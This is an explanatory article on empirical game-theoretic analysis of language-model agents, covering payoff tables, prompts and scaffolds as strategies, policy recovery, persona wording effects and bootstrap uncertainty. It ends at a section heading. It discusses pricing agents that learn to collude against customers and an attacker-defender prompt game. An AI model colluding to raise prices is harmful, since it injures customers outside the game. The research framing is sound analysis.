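# Language-model agents as strategies in empirical game analysis

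## What an empirical game is and what language-model agents change

Empirical game analysis, or empirical game-theoretic analysis, is a method for studying situations in which each participant's result depends on what the others do. An analyst simulates the participants against one another, records what each earns, and uses a table of the averages to work out which choices would be stable. Researchers developed the method around 2000, mostly for programs that bid in auctions and traded in markets. Since 2024 they have also applied it to language-model agents. A language-model agent is a language model, such as Claude or GPT, together with the prompt and the surrounding program (the scaffold) through which it observes a situation and acts.

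People and firms increasingly let these agents negotiate for them, and how well an agent does depends on whom it negotiates with. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, which covers more than 5,000 simulated negotiation games and over 30 models, reports that more capable agents increased the total gain and took more of it from weaker counterparts. A table of results for each pair of agents shows this dependence, which a ranking with one score per agent hides.

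### Players, payoffs and equilibrium

Game theory describes a situation by its players, the strategies available to each player, and the payoffs. A strategy is a rule that specifies what a player does in every circumstance that can arise. For example, "fish lightly until the other boat overfishes, then fish as hard as possible" is a strategy, while a single day's catch is only an action. A profile assigns one strategy to each player. A player's payoff is a number that measures how well they do under a given profile, in units such as money, points, or fish. If chance affects the outcome, the payoff is the average over the possible outcomes.

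Take two companies that fish the same lake, each with a language-model agent in charge of its boat. Before the boats leave port, each company gives its agent one of two prompts. The Restrained prompt (R) instructs the agent to leave enough fish for the stock to recover. The Greedy prompt (G) instructs it to catch all it can. The boats then fish for several seasons, and at the end each company counts its profit:

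| | The other company chooses R | The other company chooses G |
|---|---|---|
| A company that chooses R earns | 10 (the other earns 10) | 2 (the other earns 12) |
| A company that chooses G earns | 12 (the other earns 2) | 4 (the other earns 4) |

A best response is the strategy that earns a player the most, given what the others play. Against a restrained rival, G earns 12 and R earns 10. Against a greedy rival, G earns 4 and R earns 2. G is the best response in both cases, so a company does not need to guess what its rival will do. Both companies choose G and earn 8 in total, whereas they would have earned 20 if both had chosen R.

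The profile in which both companies choose G is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing strategy alone. A pair of strategies (s, t) is an equilibrium if u₁(s, t) ≥ u₁(s′, t) for every alternative s′ available to the first player and u₂(s, t) ≥ u₂(s, t′) for every alternative t′ available to the second. Mutual restraint is not an equilibrium, because either company could raise its payoff from 10 to 12 by switching to G. If a company plays R while its rival plays the equilibrium strategy G, it earns 2 instead of the 4 it would earn by playing G. Game theorists call this loss of 2 the regret of R.

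Some games have no equilibrium in fixed choices. In rock-paper-scissors, every choice loses to another, and the only equilibrium is for both players to pick each of the three with probability one third, which is called a mixed strategy because it randomises. Even when an equilibrium exists, players who learn by trial and error are not guaranteed to reach it. Koliou and Vouros (2025), in *Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics*, stress that learning can fail to settle on an equilibrium even in simple two-player games, so they rank profiles by how long an evolutionary process stays in them. Nash equilibrium is still the usual standard in this field.

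The fishing game is a social dilemma because each player gains by taking more or giving less, but all of them lose if everyone does so. Collusion can have the same payoffs. Suppose the two companies are sellers, with R standing for keeping the price high and G for undercutting the rival. The sellers again earn 20 together if both hold back and 8 if both compete, but now the extra profit comes at the expense of customers, who pay more. Collusion is this joint restraint among competitors, whether they agree on it or arrive at it by adjusting to each other, and it keeps their profits above the competitive level. Since the payoff table has no entry for customers, nobody can tell from the numbers alone whether cooperation is beneficial, as it is on the lake, or harmful to people outside the group, as it is between the sellers.

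### The simulation loop

In the fishing example, the payoffs were given. Textbook game theory derives them from the rules of the game. *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2025), the standard survey of the method, explains why that rarely works outside board games, card games and heavily simplified models of real life. A lake with a fish stock that regrows, random weather and two agents that can message each other is too complicated for anyone to write down the payoffs, but simulating it in a program is not especially hard.

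Social scientists had already simulated such settings using agent-based modelling. Its pioneers tended to avoid assuming rationality and equilibrium. Wellman and colleagues see a drawback in this, because a modeller can produce almost any outcome by choosing how the agents behave. Empirical game analysis keeps the simulator but narrows the agents' behaviour to the strategies a rational player would pick from those available.

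The analyst starts with a few strategies, usually the most obvious ones, and simulates the profiles they form. Each complete run is an episode. If the greedy boat earns 11, 14 and 11 in three episodes of G against R, the analyst enters their mean, 12, in the table, though in practice one wants many more than three episodes. When the table is full, the analyst computes its equilibrium and looks for a profitable deviation, a strategy outside the table that would earn more against that equilibrium. If the search finds one, the analyst adds it to the table, simulates the new profiles and solves the larger game. The analyst repeats these steps until the search finds nothing better or the budget runs out. *Analyzing Incentives for Protocol Compliance in Complex Domains* (2013), which applied the method to a network-routing protocol, recommends starting small because the solution of a restricted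 game helps the analyst decide which candidates to simulate next.

The result is an empirical game, a game whose payoff table comes from simulated episodes. Many researchers call it a meta-game because each move is the choice of a whole strategy for the underlying simulated game. Koliou and Vouros therefore reserve "action" for what an agent does inside the simulation and "strategy" for the style of play that labels a row of the table.

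A small auction from the survey illustrates the procedure. Three bidders compete for three goods sold one after another, and in each round the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. Every strategy bids a fixed fraction of what the next good would add to the value of the bidder's holdings, and the table includes the fractions 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. That makes 27 profiles, but only ten of them differ because the bidders are interchangeable. Wellman and colleagues simulated each of the ten 10,000 times. When all three bidders use 0.3, each earns 51.5 on average. A bidder who switches alone to 0.5 earns 44.2, and one who switches alone to 0.7 earns 28.9, so everyone at 0.3 is an equilibrium. It is the only equilibrium, because 0.7 is never the best choice whatever the others do, and once 0.7 is ruled out, 0.5 is never the best choice either. The closest case is against two rivals at 0.5, where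 0.3 earns 36.9 and 0.5 earns 36.8.

The survey also includes a simulation in which a newcomer bids 0.4 while the other two bid 0.3. The newcomer earns 50.48, slightly less than the 51.5 it would have earned by also bidding 0.3, so the equilibrium holds. But 0.3 is the lowest fraction in the table, so the table doesn't rule out that a bidder would do better at 0.2.

The lake example shows how much the result can depend on which strategies are included. Suppose the companies find a third prompt, Conditional (C), which has the agent fish lightly as long as the other boat does and retaliate otherwise. C earns 10 against R or another C, and 3 against G, while G earns only 5 against C because of the retaliation. Both companies choosing C is now an equilibrium, with a joint payoff of 20, since a company that switched to G would earn 5 instead of 10. Both choosing G is still an equilibrium. Someone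 who had considered only the first two prompts would have concluded that rational owners must ruin the lake, which is true in the two-prompt table but not when the owners can also choose C.

The table can differ from the situation it represents for two more reasons. The simulator is only a model of the real market or fishery, and the averages come from a limited number of noisy runs. Cassell and Wellman therefore insist that an analyst account for sampling error before trusting an equilibrium, even though it otherwise looks like that of any ordinary game.

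### Origins in auctions, markets and trading competitions

Wellman and colleagues trace the idea of a game over a deliberately restricted set of strategies to a 2000 paper by Armantier and co-authors. The earliest payoff table they found that was based on simulated rules of thumb is in William Walsh's 2001 doctoral dissertation, which studied auctions in which firms' bids determine whether a supply chain forms and who belongs to it. Walsh then joined a group at IBM that was modelling the emerging digital economy. In 2002 they published an analysis of pricing and bidding games with up to twenty agents and three strategies, which was the first paper to argue explicitly for computing equilibria of simulated tables. The approach got its present name at the University of Michigan, where Wellman (2006), in *Methods for Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, presented it as a bridge between game theory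 and simulation.

Much of the early material came from the Trading Agent Competition, a series of tournaments for which research groups wrote programs that traded in a simulated market. The 2003 supply-chain game contained an unintended social dilemma. Six agents bought components, assembled computers and sold them over 220 simulated days. Suppliers raised their prices as their capacity filled up, so components cost only half the base price on the first day, and each agent had an incentive to order in bulk immediately. When all of them did so, they were committed to their purchases before they knew the demand for computers, and if it was low, they could only cut their prices. *Strategic Interactions in the TAC 2003 Supply Chain Tournament*, by Estelle, Vorobeychik and colleagues, describes how one entrant after another switched to bulk buying during the preliminary rounds.

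Their own agent, Deep Maize, disrupted the rush. On the first day it requested 85,000 units of every component from each supplier that made it, about 170 days' worth of capacity, which left suppliers with little to offer anyone else that day. In the semifinal heat where Deep Maize did this, three of the six agents made a profit, and the best averaged $25.09 million. In the other heat, all six agents lost money, with average losses ranging from $4.83 million to $29.91 million.

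The comparison is only suggestive, because different agents played in the two heats. Jordan, Kiekintveld and Wellman point out in *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of the TAC Supply Chain Game* that a tournament generally follows one path through the possible combinations of agents, although each strategy's success depends on the others in play. A payoff table covers the combinations that the tournament skipped. Estelle and colleagues ran controlled simulations of this kind after the tournament and confirmed that blocking the early orders had raised profits across the field, including Deep Maize's.

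### Strategies written in words

A strategy in an empirical game can be anything that can play an episode and collect a payoff, including a language-model agent. *Steering Language Models with Game-Theoretic Solvers* (2024) reports equilibria over a growing set of prompts, in simulated conversations about trading fruit and scheduling meetings. For *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, a 2025 workshop paper, Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues built a table from nine language-model variants and some simpler programs that divided a set of items between them. They call each agent a meta-strategy because choosing the agent before play fixes how it will negotiate. In *GLEE* (2024), a benchmark of economic games in ordinary language, the players of the meta-game are two users, Alice and Bob, who each choose a model to represent them. In the bargaining equilibrium, Alice chooses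 Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Bob chooses Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both models are old by now, but the right choice depended on the user's role and on the other side's choice, so users could not simply pick the model with the best overall score.

Payoffs for untested strategies are harder to estimate when the strategies are described in words instead of numbers. An analyst who knows the payoffs for bidding fractions of 0.3 and 0.5 can guess the payoff at 0.4. In the auction above, the average of the two neighbouring cells is 47.85, not far from the 50.48 that simulation gave. There is no such midpoint between "leave enough fish for the stock to recover" and "catch all you can". There are also countless possible wordings, and nobody knows in advance which ones will produce similar behaviour.

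The behaviour of a language-model agent is also random and hard to inspect. A model usually samples its words from a probability distribution, so the same prompt in the same situation can produce different moves. Older simulations also involved chance, for instance in bidders' valuations, but a reader could inspect the bidding rule. *Beating the Pool, Not the Game* (2026) describes a bargaining agent, written in plain code, that always caps its own demand at somewhere between 52% and 80% of the pot. A reader can verify this range from the formula without running the agent. If an agent instead consists of a model and the prompt "be greedy", a reader can learn what it will demand only by having it play repeatedly.

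It may still be unclear what counts as the player. The five agents in *How Behavioral Structure Shapes Agent Strategy in Language-Based Economic Games* (2026) combine coded rules with calls to Claude. If the model's answer doesn't arrive, breaks the rules of the game or exceeds the budget, a coded rule supplies a legal move. The resulting payoff belongs to the combination of model, prompt and code. The developers had to freeze all three before the evaluation because, if an agent changed between episodes, its average payoff would not describe a single strategy.

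Language-model agents also need more computation for each move. The coded bargainer in *Beating the Pool, Not the Game* typically decides in less than a millisecond, while a language-model agent needs at least one call to a model. Some earlier games were also slow to run. The supply-chain agents of 2003 had 15 seconds for each of 220 days, or 55 minutes a game. But the small auction table covers ten profiles with 10,000 runs each, and in every run three bidders bid three times. That makes 900,000 bids, and each would require a model call if the bidders were language-model agents.

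## How a model, a prompt and a scaffold define a strategy

Game theorists write a strategy as a function σ(a | h), the probability that a player takes action a after observing the history h. On the lake, h might contain both boats' catches in every season so far and any messages between them. For a language-model agent, the probability also depends on how someone has set up the agent:

σ(a | h) = P(a | h; model version, system prompt, history shown, memory, tools, sampling settings)

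Before each move, the scaffold turns the history into text, adds the system prompt (the agent's standing instructions) and any output from memory and tools, and sends it all to the model. It then reads an action from the reply. Replies can vary, but if the settings stay fixed, the same history gives the same probabilities over actions. The memory's contents may change during an episode, as long as the rule for writing and reading them does not.

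Changing any one setting can change the function, including the amount of history shown, which is easy to overlook. *The Memory Curse* (2026), a study of repeated games between language-model agents, uses a prompt template with a blank for the number of recent rounds the agent can read. A fishing agent shown 20 rounds can distinguish a rival that overfished only last season from one that has overfished for years, but an agent shown one round cannot. The template also says that another round will follow with 99% probability. An agent that instead read "this is the last round" would have less reason to limit its catch.

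Temperature, a sampling setting, controls how strongly the model favours its most likely words. Suppose a model must answer with the single word R or G, where G means overfishing, and at temperature 1 it picks R 80% of the time, or with odds of 4 to 1. At temperature 0.2 the odds become 4⁵ to 1, or 1,024 to 1. If the odds stay the same each season, the agent's chance of never overfishing in ten seasons is 11% at temperature 1 and 99% at 0.2. These are very different strategies against a rival that retaliates after the first greedy season. The calculation is more complicated when a model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

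Tools and memory can change an agent's behaviour between episodes even if nobody edits the prompt. In *Game Theory Meets LLM and Agentic AI* (2025), a chapter on cybersecurity, Quanyan Zhu describes defence agents that look up records of recent intrusions before they act. If the records have grown since the last episode, the same prompt and observations may produce a different response. A model update by the vendor has a similar effect, so an analyst needs to record the model's exact version as well as its name.

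Two agents with different settings have the same strategy if they choose each action with the same probability after every history. Nobody can check every history, so it is safer to give each combination of settings its own row in the payoff table until tests show that two of them behave alike.

An agent that adapts during play also has a single strategy. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (Luo, Schoepflin and Wang, 2026) describes an adaptive agent by an internal representation Z and two functions. A decoding function φ turns the representation into a policy, φ(Zₜ) = πₜ, and an update function ω revises the representation after each round, ω(Zₜ, Sₜ) = Zₜ₊₁, where Sₜ is what happened in that round. For a language-model agent, one can take Z to be the text in the model's context. The scaffold appends each round to the text, and the next call to the model yields the next policy. The model's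 weights stay the same, but an agent that starts out restrained may turn greedy because the text has changed.

### Games in which players choose prompts

A company that deploys a language-model agent can't pick the function σ directly. It picks a prompt and gets whatever behaviour the model produces. Zhu (2025), in *Reasoning and Behavioral Equilibria in LLM-Nash Games*, builds a game on this restriction. An attacker chooses a prompt x from a set X, and a defender chooses a prompt y from a set Y. Each player's model, prompt and private information determine a probability distribution over actions. The attacker's payoff from a pair of prompts is the average over the actions that follow:

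U_A(x, y) = Σ μₓ(a) μᵧ(d) u_A(a, d), summed over all actions a and d

Here μₓ(a) is the probability that the attacker's model takes action a under prompt x, and μᵧ(d) is the probability that the defender's model takes action d under prompt y. As in the fishing table, a pair of prompts (x\*, y\*) is an equilibrium if neither player would earn more by changing only their own prompt. If both sets of prompts are finite, at least one equilibrium exists, though the players may have to randomise over prompts to reach it.

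Zhu's chapter includes a worked example based on rock-paper-scissors, in which a win pays 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. Each player has five prompts. Zhu assigns every prompt a distribution over rock, paper and scissors without naming a model, so the figures are best read as an illustration. Multiplying them out gives the attacker's payoffs (the defender's are the same with the sign reversed):

| Attacker's prompt, with probabilities of rock, paper, scissors | Randomise (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) | Exploit last move (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) | Respond to frequencies (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) | Play safe (0.25, 0.5, 0.25) | Expect bait (0.3, 0.2, 0.5) |
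|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit bias (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.08 |
| Assume uniform play (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Counter last move (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | 0 | −0.01 | −0.04 | −0.025 | 0.03 |
| Minimise risk (0.25, 0.5, 0.25) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.05 |
| Mimic (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.02 |

When the attacker's prompt is "assume uniform play" and the defender's is "respond to frequencies", both earn 0. None of the attacker's other prompts earns more against this defender prompt. The defender would earn 0 with any other prompt too, because every strategy breaks even on average against an opponent who plays all three moves equally often. The pair is therefore an equilibrium over prompts.

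This equilibrium over prompts isn't an equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors itself. The defender plays paper 60% of the time, so an attacker who could choose scissors directly would win 60% of rounds and lose 20%, for an average payoff of 0.4. Against this defender, the attacker's payoff equals 0.4 times the difference between its probabilities of scissors and rock. None of the five prompts produces scissors more often than rock, so the attacker cannot exploit the defender's bias with any one prompt or by randomising over them. If the attacker found a prompt that made the model play scissors every time, the equilibrium would disappear.

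Zhu names a different pair, "mimic" against "respond to frequencies", as the equilibrium. By the table's payoffs it isn't one, because the defender would gain 0.02 by switching to "expect bait". A smaller example in the LLM-Nash paper, with two prompts per player, also wrongly lists small positive payoffs for the attacker. With the stated distributions, all four pairs give a payoff of exactly 0, and every pair is an equilibrium only because the players are indifferent.

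These errors don't affect Zhu's general result. Against a fixed opponent, a player who can choose any distribution over actions does at least as well as one who has to choose among prompts, because each prompt yields one of those distributions. In the example, the difference is 0.4. The result doesn't carry over to opponents who respond, and Zhu notes that a larger set of prompts can leave a player worse off. Each fishing company, for instance, would have earned 10 with only the Restrained prompt available, but earned 4 once both could also choose the Greedy prompt.

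### Who chooses the model, the prompt and the history

The meaning of an equilibrium depends on which settings differ between the rows of the table. In some studies the rows are different models with the same prompt. In *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of ways to sustain cooperation, each player in the meta-game picks a model. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) enters models in a prisoner's dilemma tournament alongside classical strategies, and turns each model into a strategy by prompting it to cooperate or defect. It cautions that a line such as "Defecting is a great strategy in this game" would heavily bias the results. A comparison of models therefore holds for the prompt they shared, and they might rank differently with another prompt.

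Other studies keep one model and vary the prompt, as Zhu does. The farmers in *LLM-augmented empirical game theoretic simulation for social-ecological systems* (2025), for instance, have altruistic, balanced or rational prompts. A study can also keep both the model and the prompt and vary the history that the agent starts with. An agent whose context contains a long record of peaceful pricing may behave differently from one that starts with a record of price wars or with no record. Luo and colleagues vary all three, combining two models, four pre-game histories and three prompts into 24 meta-strategies for their pricing agents.

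Different parties control these settings. A vendor trains the model, decides when to update or retire a version, and may limit which sampling settings customers can change. The firm that deploys the agent usually chooses among the models on sale, writes the system prompt and builds the scaffold. It also decides whether a new agent inherits an old one's logs, although rivals' past moves helped shape those logs. A user of the finished product may be able to switch models or add instructions, but often can't access the system prompt. An equilibrium over prompts is therefore more useful to the deploying firm, which can act on it directly, than to a user who can only switch models and has little use for it.

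The vendor can also be a player. *Who Is Really Playing?* (2026) analyses a meta-game in which the players are language models, each of which guides a share of the people in every role and receives their combined payoff. If each model guides people in only one role, the equilibria have the same outcomes as those of the original game. If a model guides people in more than one role, its advice to one user can also affect the payoffs of its other users.

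In the fishing game, the equilibrium depends on who chooses the prompts, even though the payoff table for two boats stays the same. A boat that switches from Greedy to Restrained loses 2 and gives the other boat 8, whichever prompt the other boat uses, so an owner with a single boat has no reason to switch. Now suppose that a vendor's model guides a share p of all boats, that boats meet at random, and that the vendor wants to maximize its customers' total profit. Each switch costs the customers 2 and returns 8p to them on average, so restraint raises their total profit when p exceeds one quarter.

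### Recovering a policy by repeated queries

The function σ is hidden inside the model, but an analyst can estimate parts of it. The analyst writes a prompt describing one situation, sends it to the model many times in separate conversations, and counts the actions. If the agent answers R in 12 of 16 replies, the estimated probability of R in that situation is 75%. Repeating this for every situation gives a table of probabilities, which is the agent's recovered policy.

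The number of situations has to be small for this to work. Researchers on repeated games often assume that a player responds only to the previous round, which is called a memory-one strategy. *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (2025) gives the standard form for the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player cooperates (C) or defects (D). Five numbers describe the strategy: the probability of cooperating in the first round, and the probabilities of cooperating after CC, CD, DC and DD, where the player's own move comes first. Luo and colleagues apply the same simplification to pricing. Each state is the pair of prices from the previous round, and they query the model 16 times in each state.

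The number of queries needed rises quickly with the number of price levels. At 16 queries per state, four price levels give 16 states and require 256 queries for one agent, while fifteen levels give 225 states and require 3,600. The estimates are also fairly rough. When the true probability of an action is 50%, 16 queries give a standard error of 12.5 percentage points. An action that never appears in 16 replies could still have a probability of up to about 17% (at 95% confidence), so the queries might miss a rare price cut that starts a price war.

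More queries reduce these errors, but they don't help if the agent's choice depends on more than the last round. Consider a fishing agent that forgives a rival's first greedy season and retaliates after the second. In both seasons the agent held back and the rival did not, but the agent's probability of holding back next is 100% after the first and 0% after the second. Someone who pools the two cases would record 50% and wrongly conclude that the agent chooses at random.

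Language-model agents often have enough information to respond to more than the last round. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), the prompt for each move of a 30-round prisoner's dilemma contains the ten most recent rounds. The agent faces one of five types of fixed opponent, and the prompt never reveals which. The hypothesis is that the model builds up a picture of its opponent from those rounds. A memory-one description, which records only the last round, does not distinguish an opponent that has always cooperated from one that has cooperated only in the last round, even though an agent with ten rounds of evidence might reasonably trust the first more. That description has four states after the opening move, whereas ten rounds with four possible outcomes each can form 4¹⁰ sequences, or just over a million.

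Frequencies from actual play have the same limitation. *CoopEval* reports how often each model took each action after a given action by its co-player. Each frequency averages over whatever earlier rounds occurred, and those depend on the opponents. Direct queries avoid this dependence because the analyst sets the situation, but they can omit text that a real episode would include, such as the agent's earlier reasoning.

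To check whether the last round is enough, an analyst can keep it fixed, vary the earlier rounds and compare the answers. This check is weak with 16 queries per history, because a difference of less than about 35 percentage points could easily be chance when the probabilities are near one half. With 400 queries per history, that threshold falls to about 7 points.

### Persona wording and the outcome of a game

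Many simulations give each agent a persona, a short description of who it is and what it cares about. *When Identity Overrides Incentives* (Manoranjan and Gaikwad, 2026) tested how much personas affect whether agents reach an equilibrium. Four agents played an industrialist, a government, an environmental activist and a citizen in 53 one-round policy games. Each agent chose between two actions, such as polluting or producing cleanly. In 41 of the games, all four acting for the environment is an equilibrium, but all four acting against it is not. In the other 12, the reverse holds.

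The models were Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, all small by current standards, with the temperature at 0.2. One model played all four roles in each game. Manoranjan and Gaikwad varied whether the agents had personas and whether they read the full payoff table or only a story about the situation, and ran every game five times per condition. Qwen2.5-32B reached an equilibrium in the following shares of runs:

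| Prompt for Qwen2.5-32B | 12 games where acting against the environment is the equilibrium (60 runs) | 41 games where acting for it is the equilibrium (205 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Persona, payoffs hidden | 0% | 89.3% |
| Persona, payoffs shown | 0% | 74.6% |
| No persona, payoffs hidden | 0% | 96.1% |
| No persona, payoffs shown | 90.0% | 16.6% |

In the 12 games, removing the personas or showing the payoffs had no effect alone, but doing both raised the rate from 0% to 90%. Qwen2.5-7B reached 65% with both changes. Llama and Mistral never reached an equilibrium in those games under any condition.

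Manoranjan and Gaikwad interpret the jump as a shift from following a role to following payoffs. The right-hand column is evidence against so simple a reading, because agents that followed their payoffs should have done well in those games too, but their rate fell to 16.6%. The prompt without a persona also adds an instruction to choose "based on the payoff information provided", so the comparison changes more than the agents' identity. Finally, a run counts as an equilibrium only if all four agents choose the right action. If each agent independently did so 90% of the time, all four would do so in only 66% of runs.

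They then kept the payoffs and actions fixed and tried seven formulations of the personas. One described the personas in more detail, one reduced them to a role name, one turned them into stereotypes, and one replaced the role names with synonyms, such as "Business Leader" for "Industrialist". Another added an instruction to maximise the numerical payoff. Games averaged 2.2 to 2.4 distinct outcomes across the formulations, depending on the model, and some had as many as five.

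The counts support a weaker claim than Manoranjan and Gaikwad's conclusion that the wording of a persona affects which equilibrium the agents select. Only some of the variants test wording alone, because stereotypes and payoff instructions change what the agent is supposed to want. Repeated runs with an identical prompt can also end differently, and the reported significance test compares the models with one another instead of comparing the effect of rewording with the variation between repeated runs. Only one of the two main outcomes is an equilibrium in any given game, so a move between them takes the agents into or out of equilibrium rather than from one equilibrium to another.

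In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) give better evidence that wording alone can matter. They gave GPT-5.2, a more recent model, a strategic, payoff-maximising persona and varied only its layout: a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with 30 runs per condition, the cooperation rate differed by as much as 76 percentage points between two layouts with the same content. The same change moved another model's rate by only 1 point, so an analyst who finds one model insensitive to layout can't assume that the next will be too.

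### Whether a "cooperative" or "robust" prompt deserves its name

A label in a payoff table usually describes what the prompt's writer intended. The industrialist persona in Manoranjan and Gaikwad has a stated preference for profitability. Yet in one example, Qwen2.5-7B with this persona chose clean production when polluting had the higher payoff, citing long-term sustainability and corporate responsibility. In another example, with the payoffs shown, the same model and persona chose to pollute. The row label "profit-seeking industrialist" would misdescribe at least one of these agents.

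One label can also cover many strategies. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025), language models wrote 25 strategies for each of three attitudes, and ChatGPT-4o converted them into Python functions that take the game history and return a move. These functions play without calling the model, so testing them does not test an agent that calls the model for every move.

Luo and colleagues assign labels after measuring behaviour. They calculate a policy's average long-run payoff over all starting states in two pairings. Paired cooperativeness measures how well the policy and a given partner do together, and cooperative robustness measures how well the policy and an opponent do when the opponent plays a best response to it. On the lake, an agent that always holds back is cooperative, since it and a partner of its own kind both earn 10. It is not robust, because a best-responding opponent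 overfishes every season and earns 12 while the agent earns 2. The Conditional agent is both cooperative and robust, since it earns 10 with its own kind and still earns 10 against a best-responding opponent, which fishes lightly.

Luo and colleagues label a pretrained policy "robust colluding" if it ranks in the top third on both measures among policies from the same learning algorithm, so a policy could lose the label if others in the pool improved. The best response is a response to the policy as the analyst has recovered it. If the real agent remembers more than the last round, an opponent might be able to exploit it in ways that don't work against the recovered policy, or might find that a weakness in the recovered policy is absent from the agent.

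"Robust" has another meaning in this literature. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) calls an agent strategically robust if its action probabilities stay the same when the prompt changes but the payoffs don't. Using cooperation rates reconstructed from earlier publications, it estimates that presenting a social dilemma as sharing between friends raises cooperation by about 31 percentage points compared with a business setting. An agent might resist all exploitation under one description of the game but not under another, so resistance to exploitation and consistency across descriptions need separate tests.

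An analyst can test a label by first writing down the behavior it implies. A "cooperative" fishing agent should hold back when its rival does, and a "robust" one should also stop a greedy rival from profiting at its expense. The analyst can then query the agent in those situations and run whole episodes against an opponent that always holds back, one that always overfishes and one that overfishes once and then stops. Searching for the most damaging opponent is harder but more informative, because a few standard opponents may not expose the agent's weakness. The analyst should repeat the tests with a reworded prompt and a different layout, then freeze the settings. If the agent fails, a neutral row name, such as the model version and a prompt number, is better than a misleading description.

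## Estimating the payoff table and finding its equilibria

Once the agents are fixed, an analyst can fill in the payoff table. In their bargaining study, Smithline and colleagues work from single negotiations to an equilibrium and estimate the uncertainty. They follow a procedure from Li and Wellman (2024), *A Meta-Game Evaluation Framework for Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, where most of the contestants were programs that had learned to negotiate by trial and error.

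### The bargaining game and the choice of agents

Two agents negotiate over a set of items. Each knows what the items are worth to itself but not to the other. The talks last at most three or five rounds, depending on the version of the game. A deal loses value with every round (discounting). If the talks fail, each agent receives an outside option, a payoff it can get without the other's consent.

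Suppose the two fishing companies have to divide four nets and an engine. The first company values each net at 1 and the engine at 6, and the second values each net at 2 and the engine at 2, so the whole pool is worth 10 to each company. If the first takes the engine and the second takes the nets, they earn 6 and 8. The opposite division gives them 4 and 2. With a discount of 10% a round, the better deal is worth 5.4 and 7.2 in the second round and 4.86 and 6.48 in the third. If the first company has an outside option worth 5 in every round, it should accept this deal in the first or second round and refuse it in the third. A good negotiator therefore has to work out what the other side wants, propose a trade that takes advantage of the difference in their valuations, and recognize when a deal is worth less than the outside option.

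Smithline and colleagues made 35 agents by combining five models with seven prompts, each giving more strategic advice than the last. A table of all 35 would need 630 pairings, including each agent against a copy of itself. At about 200 sampled settings per pairing, that is about 126,000 settings. They selected nine agents for the main analysis, which cut the table to 45 pairings and about 9,000 settings. They also included baselines for comparison, such as simple rule-based negotiators and agents trained by reinforcement learning.

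Even if nine agents are in equilibrium among themselves, one of the other 26 might do better against that equilibrium. An analyst can check this without filling in the full payoff table by having each omitted agent play only against the agents that have positive probability in the equilibrium.

### From negotiations to a symmetric table

A setting specifies such things as the item values and the outside options. An agent could look strong simply because it kept drawing the better side, so Smithline and colleagues swapped the roles. Let u₁(s, t) be the average payoff of the player in the first role when it uses agent s and the other uses t, and let u₂(t, s) be the payoff of the player in the second role when the first uses t and the second uses s. The table then needs only one number for s against t:

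u(s, t) = ½ [u₁(s, t) + u₂(t, s)]

If an agent earns 6.4 in the first role and 5.2 in the second against the same opponent, its entry is the average, 5.8. The game is now symmetric because both players choose from the same list of agents and their payoffs depend only on which agents they choose. The analyst can then look for a symmetric equilibrium, in which both players use the same mixture of agents.

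Averaging across the two roles suits someone who wants a good all-round negotiator, but it would mislead a firm that only sells, since an agent can be excellent in one role and poor in the other. *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (2026) instead uses the GLEE data to build two-player tables for 13 models, with separate payoffs for the two roles, Alice and Bob, and computes the mixed equilibria of every table.

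### Uncertainty in the equilibrium

A standard error is enough to describe the sampling error in a single entry of the table. The sampling error in an equilibrium is harder to describe, because the equilibrium depends on all the entries and can change abruptly when one of them changes slightly. In the auction with three bidding fractions, a bidder facing two rivals who use 0.5 earns only 0.1 more by using 0.3 than by using 0.5. If the estimated payoff for using 0.5 were 0.2 higher, everyone using 0.5 would be a second equilibrium.

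*Bootstrap Statistics for Empirical Games*, by Wiedenbeck, Cassell and Wellman, applied a standard statistical method, the bootstrap, to this problem. The bootstrap treats the recorded episodes as a stand-in for all the episodes that could have occurred, and draws new samples of the same size from them, with replacement. For the three episodes in which the greedy boat earned 11, 14 and 11 against a restrained one, a resample might contain 11, 11 and 11, or 14, 11 and 14. Over many resamples, the average is 11 about 30% of the time, 12 about 44%, 13 about 22% and 14 about 4%. Restraint would have earned 10, so greed is the better reply in every resample, but three episodes are far too few to trust the percentages.

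For a whole game, the analyst resamples the data behind every entry, builds a new table, solves it and records the statistics of interest, such as an agent's regret. Smithline and colleagues repeated this 1,000 times and computed an equilibrium for each resample. The middle 95% of the results gives an interval for each statistic. More episodes per pair would narrow the interval but require more model calls.

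The resampling should follow the source of the randomness. Li and Wellman compared training algorithms, which can produce quite different negotiators from different random starting points, so they trained each learning method ten times and resampled the training runs. Each pair of resulting policies had played 20,000 simulated games, so the noise left in a single payoff entry was small by comparison. A language-model agent has no training run to repeat, and its results vary with the settings drawn and the words the model samples. If two agents play the same setting in both roles, the analyst should keep the two results together when resampling, because a setting with generous outside options raises both results.

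Averaging regret over bootstrap resamples can hide the fact that different resamples have different equilibria. Suppose an agent is in the equilibrium, with zero regret, in 700 of 1,000 resamples, and the other 300 have a different equilibrium in which its regret is 1. Its mean regret is 0.3, a value that occurs in none of the resampled tables. Regret also can't fall below zero, so sampling error pushes its average up, and even an agent that belongs in the equilibrium will usually have a small positive mean regret. The bootstrap covers only the variation present in the data, so it doesn't measure the effect of a reworded prompt, a newer version of the model, or item values outside the sampled range.

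### Scoring an agent by its regret

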